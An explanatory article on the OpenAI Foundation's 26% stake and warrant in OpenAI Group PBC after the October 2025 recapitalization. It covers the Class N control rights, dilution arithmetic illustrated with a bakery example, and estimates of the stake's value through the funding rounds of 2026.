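# The OpenAI Foundation's equity stake and warrant in OpenAI Group PBC

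## OpenAI's nonprofit, its company and the October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI, the San Francisco organization behind the chatbot ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business. The charity is the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a nonprofit corporation called OpenAI, Inc. until 2025. The business is OpenAI Group PBC (the company), which develops and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation appoints the company's board of directors. On October 28, 2025, in a recapitalization, the holders of old claims on OpenAI's profits exchanged them for ordinary stock. The Foundation received 26% of the company (its stake) and a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later if the share price rises far enough.

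### From research charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They and other backers, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI (2024) later reported that cash donations came to $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud providers also gave computing credits and discounts, with $1.8 million coming from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google.

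The founders had assumed that progress would depend more on the ideas of top researchers than on large computers, but by 2019 they had changed their minds. They estimated that it would cost on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not supply that much money, and a charity cannot sell shares in itself because it has no owners who could receive a profit.

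In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and repay them out of profits up to a limit, called the profit cap. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds. Any profits beyond the caps (the above-cap profits) belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

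The nonprofit's board also controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money as a result. The nonprofit therefore had both control of the business and a claim on any profit that investors could not keep. The recapitalization preserved that control through new legal arrangements and replaced the profit claim.

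The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI built its first commercial product in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. By the end of 2024, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and the $10 billion estimate looked far too low.

### The plan of December 2024 and its reversal

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI's board set out a plan to turn the capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. OpenAI again needed capital, and it explained that investors were willing to provide the larger sums but wanted conventional equity. The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisors. It would lose the business to the new PBC, which was to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".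 The nonprofit would instead hire a staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a critics' assessment from the following year, describes that plan as a typical PBC beside an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety or security. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorney general of each state has a duty to protect the public's interest in it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after news of the planned conversion, and retained outside lawyers and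 a financial advisor, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation, and the two offices coordinated.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a different plan, under which the nonprofit would keep control of the business and become a large shareholder in it. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a more active role for the attorneys general, referring to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

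The reversal affected only control of the company, and both plans replaced the nonprofit's claim on above-cap profits with shares. Altman, by then chief executive, defended that exchange in a letter to employees, saying the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate but less so in a world with many strong AGI companies. "This is not a sale", he added, "but a change of structure to something simpler." Later in the year, before the deal closed, OpenAI gave its first estimate of the value of the nonprofit's shares, saying they would be worth more than $100 billion.

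### The closing and the owners

The attorneys general recorded their consent in two documents, the restructuring agreements. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated October 27, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Under the agreements, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, for as long as it holds a special class of shares (the Class N stock), and it can also remove them. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can order safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.

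The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* shows how ownership was divided at closing, and Microsoft (2025) gives the dollar value of Microsoft's stake.

| Owner | Share of the company at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

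The first two values are disclosed figures, and each implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company ($130 billion divided by 0.26, or $135 billion divided by 0.27). The third value is 47% of that valuation. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than that of the Foundation, the charity that controls the company. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft, the venture capital firms, the employees and the Foundation now all hold regular equity, without profit caps.

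The Foundation's 26% stake does not include the warrant, which will give the Foundation additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### Shares, valuation, dilution and warrants in a small company

As a simpler example, suppose a bakery has 100 shares, each an equal slice of ownership, and a local charity owns 26 of them. The charity is entitled to 26% of any profit the bakery pays out to its owners, and to 26% of the proceeds if someone buys the whole business and it has no debts. It has no right to take 26% of the bakery's cash. The shares are valuable, but they give the charity no money to spend until the bakery pays a dividend or somebody buys them.

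Now someone buys a share for $10. Multiplying that price by the number of shares gives the bakery a valuation of $1,000 and makes the charity's holding worth $260, though nobody has paid $1,000 for the bakery. A valuation applies the price of the latest deal to every share, even if that deal involved only a small part of them. For a company on a stock exchange, the latest deal is seconds old. OpenAI is still unlisted, so the company's valuations come from occasional private transactions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first public sale of shares has been delayed until 2027.

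Next, the bakery sells 25 new shares to an investor at $10 each to pay for a new oven. Its valuation is $1,000 just before the money arrives (pre-money) and $1,250 just after (post-money), because it now also has the investor's $250. The charity still has 26 shares, but there are now 125 in total, so its percentage has dropped from 26% to 20.8%. This drop is called dilution. It doesn't make the charity poorer, because 26 shares at $10 each are still worth $260.

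The charity would be poorer if the bakery sold the new shares too cheaply. At $5 each, the investor would get 50 shares for the same $250. The business would be worth $1,250 and have 150 shares, so the charity's 26 would be worth about $217. A falling percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether an owner has lost money, and the price of the new shares matters more.

The oven example also shows that a company's valuation can rise without a rise in its share price. The bakery's valuation went up by a quarter while its share price stayed at $10. The difference is large for a company that raises money as often as OpenAI does, and the Foundation's warrant uses the share price as its test.

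OpenAI's recent funding rounds diluted Microsoft's stake in the for-profit business from 32.5% to roughly 27%. If the rounds account for the whole difference, the shares issued in them make up about 17% of the enlarged company.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price, also called the strike price. Suppose the bakery gives the charity a warrant to buy 10 more shares 15 years from now at $100 each, ten times today's price. If the shares then trade at $90, the warrant is worthless because the charity could buy them for less on the market. If they trade at $150, the charity can pay $1,000 for shares worth $1,500, a gain of $500. The bakery could also waive the payment and give the charity $500 worth of shares, or three and a third shares. The table compares the warrant with the 26 shares the charity already has, ignoring the slight dilution from any new shares issued under the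 warrant.

| Share price in year 15 | Value of the 26 shares | Value of the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $260 | $0 |
| $90 | $2,340 | $0 |
| $150 | $3,900 | $500 |
| $300 | $7,800 | $2,000 |

When the share price doubles from $150 to $300, the shares double in value and the warrant quadruples, but when the price rises from $10 to $90, the warrant still pays nothing. OpenAI says the Foundation's warrant works similarly, diluting no one today and giving the Foundation more equity the further the share price is above the set price at the end of the 15 years.

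### What a public benefit corporation is

The directors of an ordinary corporation run it mainly for the shareholders. If the bakery's owners rewrite its charter to name a public purpose, such as feeding the town's schoolchildren, it becomes a PBC. Its directors must then balance that purpose and the interests of other people the business affects against the shareholders' return. They could sell bread to schools at cost and defend the decision as part of their job. The bakery is still a business whose owners can collect dividends and sell their shares. Altman's letter named the AI companies Anthropic and xAI and the clothing maker Patagonia as other examples of PBCs.

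A duty to balance interests leaves directors considerable discretion, because it does not settle which interest should win. The restructuring agreements limit that discretion at OpenAI on questions of safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. PBC status does not by itself give a charity shares in a company or power over its board. The Foundation received its stake through the exchange and holds its power over the board through the Class N stock.

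### A charity with one asset

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists the nonprofit's total assets at the end of 2024 as $14.7 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites The New York Times's findings from the next year's filing: on December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to a further $26.8 billion of its shares. Together, these were worth more than 10,000 times the nonprofit's total assets a year earlier and made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

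The jump exaggerates how much richer the charity became, because it already had its claim on above-cap profits in 2024, and a balance sheet of $14.7 million plainly gave that claim little or no value. But the jump does show what the Foundation's wealth now consists of and how much it can change with the company's price. In November 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a price two and a half times the one at closing. OpenAI had been aiming for at least $1.4 trillion in September but, EconoTimes reports, lowered the target after investors showed less interest than it expected. One percent of the company is worth $1.5 billion less at $1.25 trillion than at $1.4 trillion, while the Foundation's grants in all of 2025 came to about $41 million.

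*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents the link between the company's success and the Foundation's wealth as a strength of the design, because the Foundation has more to spend on philanthropy when the company does better. But the Foundation also oversees the company, through directors, all but one of whom also sat on the company's board at the closing, and through a committee that can stop a product from going on sale. It may therefore have to make decisions that lower the value of almost everything it owns. How closely is the Foundation's wealth tied to the company's share price, and what does that tie reward?

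## What the Foundation's shares entitle it to: money and control

The Foundation's ordinary shares tie its wealth to the company's share price. Its power over the company comes mainly from the Class N stock and does not change with the company's value. The two holdings are easy to confuse because in most companies a shareholder's influence grows with the number of shares it owns.

### What the ordinary shares carry

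OpenAI says all its equity holders own the same type of traditional stock and share proportionally in its gains, so a 10% rise in the share price raises the value of the Foundation's stake and Microsoft's by 10% each. The Foundation's stake was valued at $130 billion at closing, which is 26% of the company's valuation, with nothing added for the power to choose the board.

The Foundation's share of the money may not be strictly proportional to its shareholding, because the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that fixes its classes of shares, allows for preferred stock. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by Donovan for a firm that registers companies, reports that the company may issue up to 17,870,000,001 common shares, along with about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. Preferred stock usually ranks ahead of common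 stock when a company is sold or closes down. Suppose the investor who paid for the bakery's oven holds 25 preferred shares, with a right to get the $250 back first. If the bakery then sells for only $300, the investor takes $250 and the other 100 shares divide $50, so the charity gets $13 for its 26 shares. With a single type of stock, it would have received about $62. If the bakery sells for $1,250 or more, the investor gets at least $250 by sharing equally, so the preference makes no difference.

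OpenAI's description suggests that no holder ranks ahead of the Foundation, and a company doesn't have to issue every share its certificate authorizes. But anyone valuing the stake in a bad scenario would need to check the terms of the preferred series. The authorized totals are maximums, so they can't be used to work out how many shares the Foundation owns or what one share costs.

Ordinary shares also let shareholders who hold at least 2% of the company, alone or together, sue on its behalf if the directors neglect its public purpose. The Foundation holds well over 2% by itself. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI* that such a suit now has a better chance in a Delaware court because the company's charter contains the safety mission. The Foundation would lose this right if it sold nearly all its shares,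 but as holder of the Class N stock it could replace the directors instead of suing them.

### The powers attached to the Class N stock

Paragraphs 2, 7 and 19 of the California Attorney General's memorandum cover the Class N stock. Paragraph 2 uses the word "sole" for the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors but not for its power to remove them, so the wording would allow someone else to remove directors too.

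Class N may consist of a single share. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) refers to "a special share of Class N stock". The final 1 in 17,870,000,001 would be consistent with a single share, although this is an inference from the number.

Paragraph 7 lists six things the company may not do without the Foundation's prior written approval. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain changes, which partly overlap with the six in paragraph 7.

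| Proposed action | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the company's corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Change the company's mission | Required | Required |
| Sell the company or its material assets | Required | Required if control changes |
| Issue more Class N stock | Required | Not listed |
| Issue or create other stock that votes on electing directors | Required, with an exception for Class B stock | Required if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
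| Change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Required | Required if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
| Move either headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |

The notice gives the attorney general's office three weeks to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if it objects, prepare to go to court, but it does not give the office a veto. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed. In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Delaware agreement has matching notice duties, except for the one about headquarters.

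Under Paragraph 7, the company does not need the Foundation's consent to hire a chief executive, set a budget, or sell new shares that carry no vote on directors. Because the company can sell such shares, the Foundation has no general right to block its own dilution. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi is scathing about the financial terms but fairly satisfied with the control rights, and would have liked them to include appointing and firing the chief executive directly.

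Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business and could order it to do or stop doing anything. The Foundation now has to work through the company's directors, except on safety and security, where the Safety and Security Committee has an approval right under a separate contract. If the Foundation objects to a large commercial contract, it can replace the directors who approved it and hope their successors act differently. That takes time, and thezvi expects the extra layer to make a big difference when events move fast.

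### Selling shares, and being diluted

The Foundation keeps its powers under paragraphs 2 and 7 for as long as it holds Class N stock, and neither paragraph requires it to hold any ordinary shares. It could therefore sell its whole stake, have no further interest in the company's profits, and still choose every director. A buyer would get the shares' financial rights but no power to appoint directors. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, present this as a risk that investors should know about. They are campaigning for tougher regulation, but the wording of the memorandum supports them on this point.

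Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors either. Not For Private Gain estimates that the company's March 2026 funding round would have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, if all the money bought new shares. The Foundation kept its right to fill every board seat after the round. Only issuing new Class N stock could weaken that right, and the Foundation would have to approve it.

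So nobody can take over the company's board by buying up ordinary shares. That may have been part of the purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly in response to Elon Musk's unsolicited takeover bid. The newspaper noted that founders commonly use such powers to entrench themselves.

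Control of this kind protects whoever sits on the Foundation's board, and in September 2026 nine of its ten directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock would chiefly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Here the law does much more to separate control from ownership than to separate the people who exercise control from the people they are supposed to supervise.

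### Removal by a two-thirds vote

Not For Private Gain reads Article V of the certificate as also letting the company's shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's summary mentions only the Foundation's power to replace directors "at any time".

If the Foundation owns 26% of the shares, winning such a vote against its wishes would require the support of about 90% of the other shares. This assumes that every ordinary share carries one vote, that the Foundation votes all of its shares against removal, and that the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, whether or not their owners vote. If the Foundation owns a fraction *f* of the shares, the proportion of the other shares needed is (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*), which at 26% is 0.667 ÷ 0.74.

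| Foundation's share of the votes | Agreement needed among all other holders |
|---|---|
| Above 33.3% | Impossible |
| 26% (at closing) | 90% |
| 22.3% (estimate after the March 2026 round) | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

On these assumptions, Microsoft had a veto at closing over removing the Foundation's chosen directors. Without Microsoft's 27%, employees and other investors had 47% of the votes, far short of the two-thirds needed. Even with Microsoft's support, a removal would fail if more than about 7% of the company's shares, not counting the Foundation's, were voted against it or not voted. The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore add something to its control by making its directors harder to remove. If it sold them all, the share of the other holders' votes needed to remove a director would fall from 90% to 67%.

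The result depends on the voting rules. If the Foundation's ordinary shares had no vote on removal, the figure would be 67% regardless of how many it owned. If the threshold were two-thirds of the votes cast, low turnout would help the Foundation. With a 26% stake and only 80% of the other shares voting, removal would need about 96% of those other votes. If one class carried several votes per share, ownership percentages would no longer match voting percentages.

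Paragraph 7 of the memorandum gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. It requires the Foundation's approval for new stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors", but exempts issuing Class B common stock in an acquisition or similar deal, and authorizing more of it. thezvi reads this as a rule that Class B holders can't vote. The wording suggests the opposite, because stock without a vote would not need an exemption from a rule about voting stock. It is unclear how a Class B vote on electing directors would fit with the Foundation's sole power to appoint them. The vote might matter only if the Class N stock ceased to exist, but that is a guess. Before using the percentages above, a reader should check Articles IV and V of the certificate for which classes vote on removal, how many votes each share has, and what total the two-thirds is measured against.

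Even if a vote succeeded, shareholders could remove only three directors from the nine-member board of September 2026 in twelve months, and the Foundation alone would appoint the replacements. Shareholders could remove three more a year later, but they could never install their own candidates. Without the one-third limit, they could dismiss each new appointee immediately, and the Foundation's power to appoint directors would mean little.

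The vote could still influence directors even if shareholders never use it. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could remove directors they consider too devoted to the mission, and a director who expects that may become more cautious. The threat looks remote with a 90% threshold, but it would become more credible if the Foundation sold much of its stake or if later funding rounds diluted that stake much further.

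### A public listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing (Fortune, 2026). Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's rights when the company lists. Those rights depend on the Foundation holding Class N stock, and a listing does not by itself change who holds that stock.

The risk to the Foundation's powers arises before a public listing, when companies commonly rewrite their certificates of incorporation and rearrange their share classes. A rewrite that disproportionately harmed the Class N holder would need the Foundation's approval, and an amendment that materially reduced the Class N rights would also require notice to the attorneys general. On paper, the Foundation can therefore keep its powers through a listing if its board insists.

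Whether the Foundation will insist is not yet public. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Foundation still held the Class N stock and that the company's charter had not been amended since the restructuring. It called on OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the power to appoint and remove directors and the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. According to Aguilar and Bracy, OpenAI would be the first 501(c)(3) charity to take a company it controls public. Their coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before it goes public. A prospectus has to describe the voting rights of the shares on offer, so a listing should at least reduce the uncertainty about who votes on what.

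### Who can give up the Class N stock

Under Paragraph 2, only the Foundation's board can decide when, "if ever", to relinquish the stock. Neither the company nor a shareholder vote can take it away. If the board did so, the Foundation would lose its appointment power and all six approval rights. thezvi asks what would happen if Altman wanted the board to give up the stock, and regards the board as too close to him to refuse.

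That is a judgment about the directors, and the law does constrain them somewhat. They owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and the attorneys general can go to court to enforce those duties. The notice rule is a less certain protection, because paragraph 19 does not list surrender of the Class N stock among the events that trigger it. Surrender would most naturally count as a change of control, but the memorandum does not define that term. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its own notice right more broadly, as covering "significant changes in corporate governance", and few changes would be more significant than this one. The Foundation's accounts might not warn outsiders, because the $130 billion valuation assigns no value to control and so would not fall if the Foundation gave control away.

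## Working out what the stake is worth as the company raises money

The Foundation's shares were worth $130 billion at closing. Their current value is the company's latest valuation multiplied by the percentage the Foundation still owns. News reports usually give the valuation, but the percentage takes some arithmetic because it falls each time the company issues shares to somebody else.

### The formula

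The stake's value is the percentage owned multiplied by the valuation of the whole company. A funding round changes the percentage like this:

*percentage after the round = percentage before × (pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation)*

The fraction in brackets is the part of the enlarged company that the old shares make up. For the bakery, 26% × ($1,000 ÷ $1,250) gives the 20.8% found earlier.

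Just after a round, the stake is worth the new percentage times the post-money valuation. The post-money valuation cancels out, leaving the old percentage times the pre-money valuation. The amount raised therefore doesn't affect the stake's value, as long as the price per share stays the same.

If shares issued to staff make up a fraction *s* of the company's new total, the Foundation's percentage is also multiplied by (1 − *s*). These shares bring in no cash, so they can make existing owners poorer. If the bakery gives its bakers 25 new shares, it is still worth $1,000, and the charity's 26 shares out of 125 are worth $208 instead of $260. The bakery presumably gets better or cheaper work in return, but that benefit is hard to measure. A company that pays for an acquisition in shares gets a business in exchange, so its owners lose value only if it overpays.

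The Foundation's 26% already accounts for some staff awards. Microsoft described its 27% at closing as a diluted figure that included all owners, and the percentages for Microsoft, the Foundation and everyone else add up to 100%, so the Foundation's figure must be on the same basis. Only shares issued and awards granted since closing should reduce it further.

### The March 2026 round

In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen other investors at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. The table starts from the 26% stake disclosed at closing and assumes that all the money bought new shares and that the company issued no others.

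| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $852 billion − $122 billion | $730 billion |
| Foundation's new percentage | 26% × (730 ÷ 852) | 22.3% |
| Value of the stake | 22.3% × $852 billion | about $190 billion |

The shortcut gives the same answer, since 26% of $730 billion is $189.8 billion. The Foundation owned nearly four percentage points less of the company than at closing, but its stake was worth about $60 billion more on paper. The company's valuation had risen by $352 billion since October. New investors' cash accounted for $122 billion of that, and the other $230 billion came from a higher price for existing shares. The Foundation's gain is 26% of that $230 billion.

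Multiplying the old percentage by the new valuation overstates the stake by roughly $32 billion, because it counts a quarter of the cash the investors had just put in as the Foundation's. That calculation gives 26% × $852 billion, or about $222 billion.

If some of the $122 billion bought shares from existing owners, the company issued fewer new ones and the Foundation's percentage is higher than the estimate above. If $22 billion was spent that way, the Foundation would own 23%, worth about $196 billion. If all the money bought new shares but the company also issued shares to staff between October and March, the percentage is lower. Staff shares equal to 2% of the enlarged company would reduce it to 21.8%, worth about $186 billion. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at "close to $200 billion", which is near the top of this range.

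### The round that opened in November 2026

The next price took longer to settle. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* describes early talks with investors at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, shortly after Altman said the company would not go public in 2026. By the end of September, OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Two investors told Reuters that the starting point was $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026).

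Then AI shares fell. Some investors cut their commitments, and the company lowered its target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). On November 6 it closed on a first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, from investors including SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX.

Reports differ on how much has come in since. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeats CNBC's November 12 figure of $15 billion. A December 1 Financial Times report, summarized by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, puts the amount secured at about $11 billion and says the company has given investors more time to commit. It is also unclear whether the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money or post-money.

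For valuing the stake, neither uncertainty matters much. Starting from 22.3% (22.28% before rounding):

| Assumption about the round | Foundation's percentage | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion raised, $1.25 trillion post-money | 22.1% | $276 billion |
| $11 billion raised, $1.25 trillion pre-money | 22.1% | $278 billion |
| $20 billion raised, $1.25 trillion post-money | 21.9% | $274 billion |

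The answers are within $5 billion of each other. The price cut had a much larger effect. At the $1.4 trillion valuation the company wanted in September, the stake would have been worth about $312 billion, so weaker demand reduced its paper value by roughly $35 billion. Shares issued to staff since closing could also matter more than the details of the round. If they came to 5% of the company, the Foundation would own about 21%, worth $262 billion.

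Put together, the history since the recapitalization looks like this. The December 2025 row comes from the tax filing discussed below.

| Date | Company's valuation | Foundation's percentage | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | $500 billion (implied) | 26% (disclosed) | $130 billion (disclosed) |
| December 31, 2025 | $539 billion (implied) | 26% (assumed) | $140.2 billion (disclosed) |
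| March 2026 | $852 billion (reported) | 22.3% (estimate) | $190 billion (estimate) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (reported) | 22.1% (estimate) | $276 billion (estimate) |

The company's valuation has risen 2.5 times since closing, but the value of the Foundation's stake has risen only 2.1 times. Assuming the company issued shares only in these two rounds, the share price has also risen 2.1 times, because the Foundation still holds the same number of shares. The smaller figure is therefore the better measure of progress toward the warrant's set price.

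### The 2025 tax filing

In that table, only the $140.2 billion for December 31, 2025, comes from the Foundation's own accounts after closing. The figure is from the tax filing that The New York Times described on December 1, 2026, in the report excerpted on Slashdot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same amount.

Dividing $140.2 billion by 26% gives a valuation of about $539 billion for the whole company. Using the larger total of $167 billion would overstate the valuation at about $642 billion, because that total includes $26.8 billion of share rights that the 26% leaves out.

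The implied $539 billion is about 8% above the valuation at closing two months earlier. Rounding can't explain the gap, because any stake between 25.5% and 26.5% implies a valuation between $529 billion and $550 billion. The most likely explanation is that the Foundation used an appraiser's estimate of the shares' value on the last day of the year, although the reported figures don't show how it arrived at the number.

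Three months later, investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding their money, 35% more than the filing implies. The company may have gained that much in a quarter. An appraiser may also have discounted the Foundation's shares, as is common, because they are hard to sell or because newer investors hold better terms. Either way, the filing is a poor guide to the stake's value in December 2026. The Times noted that the figure had almost certainly risen during the year, and at the November price the stake is worth nearly twice the amount in the filing.

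### Why $276 billion is a figure on paper

The first $11 billion of the November round bought less than 1% of the company, and only investors willing to pay the price take part in a private round. On a stock exchange, investors who think the price is too high can also influence it, by selling shares they already own or betting on a fall.

Such investors appear to be numerous. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest in the round, and that filling it had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, Faisal writes. Unlike new investors, existing ones have a reason to accept a high price, because a lower one would reduce the reported value of the shares they already hold. The $1.25 trillion price may still be right, but it is weaker evidence of the company's worth than the same price from many new investors would be.

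Investors also have trouble checking the company's finances, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, describes their frustration. In September the company told investors that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and EconoTimes reports that quarterly performance was almost 20% below the company's internal projections. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times $50 billion, so buyers are paying mostly for future growth, and modest changes in their expectations can move the price substantially.

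Investors in private rounds often get preferred shares, which creates another gap between the headline valuation and the value of ordinary shares. Suppose the investor who pays $250 for 25 of the bakery's 125 shares has a right to be repaid first, and the bakery has an even chance of selling for $2,000 or only $100.

| | Bakery sells for $2,000 | Bakery sells for $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
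| Investor's 25 preferred shares | $400 | $100 | $250 |
| Charity's 26 ordinary shares | $416 | $0 | $208 |

On average the investor gets back what it paid, so $10 a share is a fair price for the preferred shares. Applying that price to every share values the bakery at $1,250 and the charity's shares at $260. But on average the whole bakery is worth only $1,050 and the charity's shares only $208. The $10 price overstates the value of the charity's shares by a quarter because they lack the protection the investor paid for.

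This applies to OpenAI only if the investors in 2026 received preferred shares with a right to be repaid first. Even then, the effect would be smaller than at the bakery unless a collapse were about as likely. The $122 billion and the $11 billion together are little more than a tenth of the November valuation, so the company would have to lose most of its value before such a right cost the Foundation much.

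The size of the stake is a more serious problem than its terms, because the Foundation could not sell $276 billion of shares at anything like the current price. The stake is about 14 times the $20 billion round that the company was still struggling to fill in December. Investors in that round were putting money into the business, whereas the money from a sale of the Foundation's shares would go to the Foundation. Since the Foundation appoints the company's directors, buyers might also suspect that it knew something they didn't, and offer less.

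Even a very large public offering could absorb only part of a holding this large. When the rival AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised more than $100 billion by Faisal's account and $81 billion by Landymore's. The higher figure is a little over a third of the Foundation's stake. So $276 billion is useful for comparing the Foundation with other owners, or with itself a year earlier, but it is a poor guide to how much money the Foundation could raise.

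### The plan to list the shares

When the company filed its initial paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, it reportedly hoped to be valued at $1 trillion when it listed. Private investors have since invested at a higher valuation, but the listing has been postponed, first beyond 2026 and then to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's listing gives some idea of the risk. Investors had expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, but the listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less. If OpenAI listed at a quarter below its November valuation, the Foundation's stake would be worth about $207 billion instead of $276 billion. The Foundation would have the same number of shares but would have lost nearly $70 billion on paper, more than it gained between closing and March.

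Companies usually sell new shares when they list, so the dilution formula applies again. Suppose the company raised $80 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation's percentage would fall from 22.1% to 20.8%, but its stake would still be worth $276 billion. Preferred shares in a private company normally turn into ordinary shares at a listing, which would remove any gap in value between the investors' shares and the Foundation's. Existing owners usually have to agree not to sell for some months after the listing, so the Foundation's shares would probably have a public price well before it could sell them.

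The company will probably issue more shares after a listing. Its operating loss was $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than the first part of the November round raised. In July, The Information counted more than $665 billion in commitments to pay for chips and data centers, a figure Deutscher cites. The company can cover part of that with revenue and borrowing, but it may well sell shares to cover some of it.

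The effect on the Foundation would depend on the price investors pay. Suppose the company needs another $200 billion and is really worth $1.25 trillion before raising it. If investors buy in at that valuation, the Foundation's share falls to 19%, but its stake keeps its value. If they pay only half that price, its share falls to 16.7% of a business now worth $1.45 trillion, or about $243 billion. The Foundation would permanently lose $33 billion to the new investors, even if the market later recognized what the business was worth. The Foundation is at risk if the company runs short of cash while its share price is low, because a company with large fixed commitments can't always choose when to raise money.

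### A 5% stake for the US government

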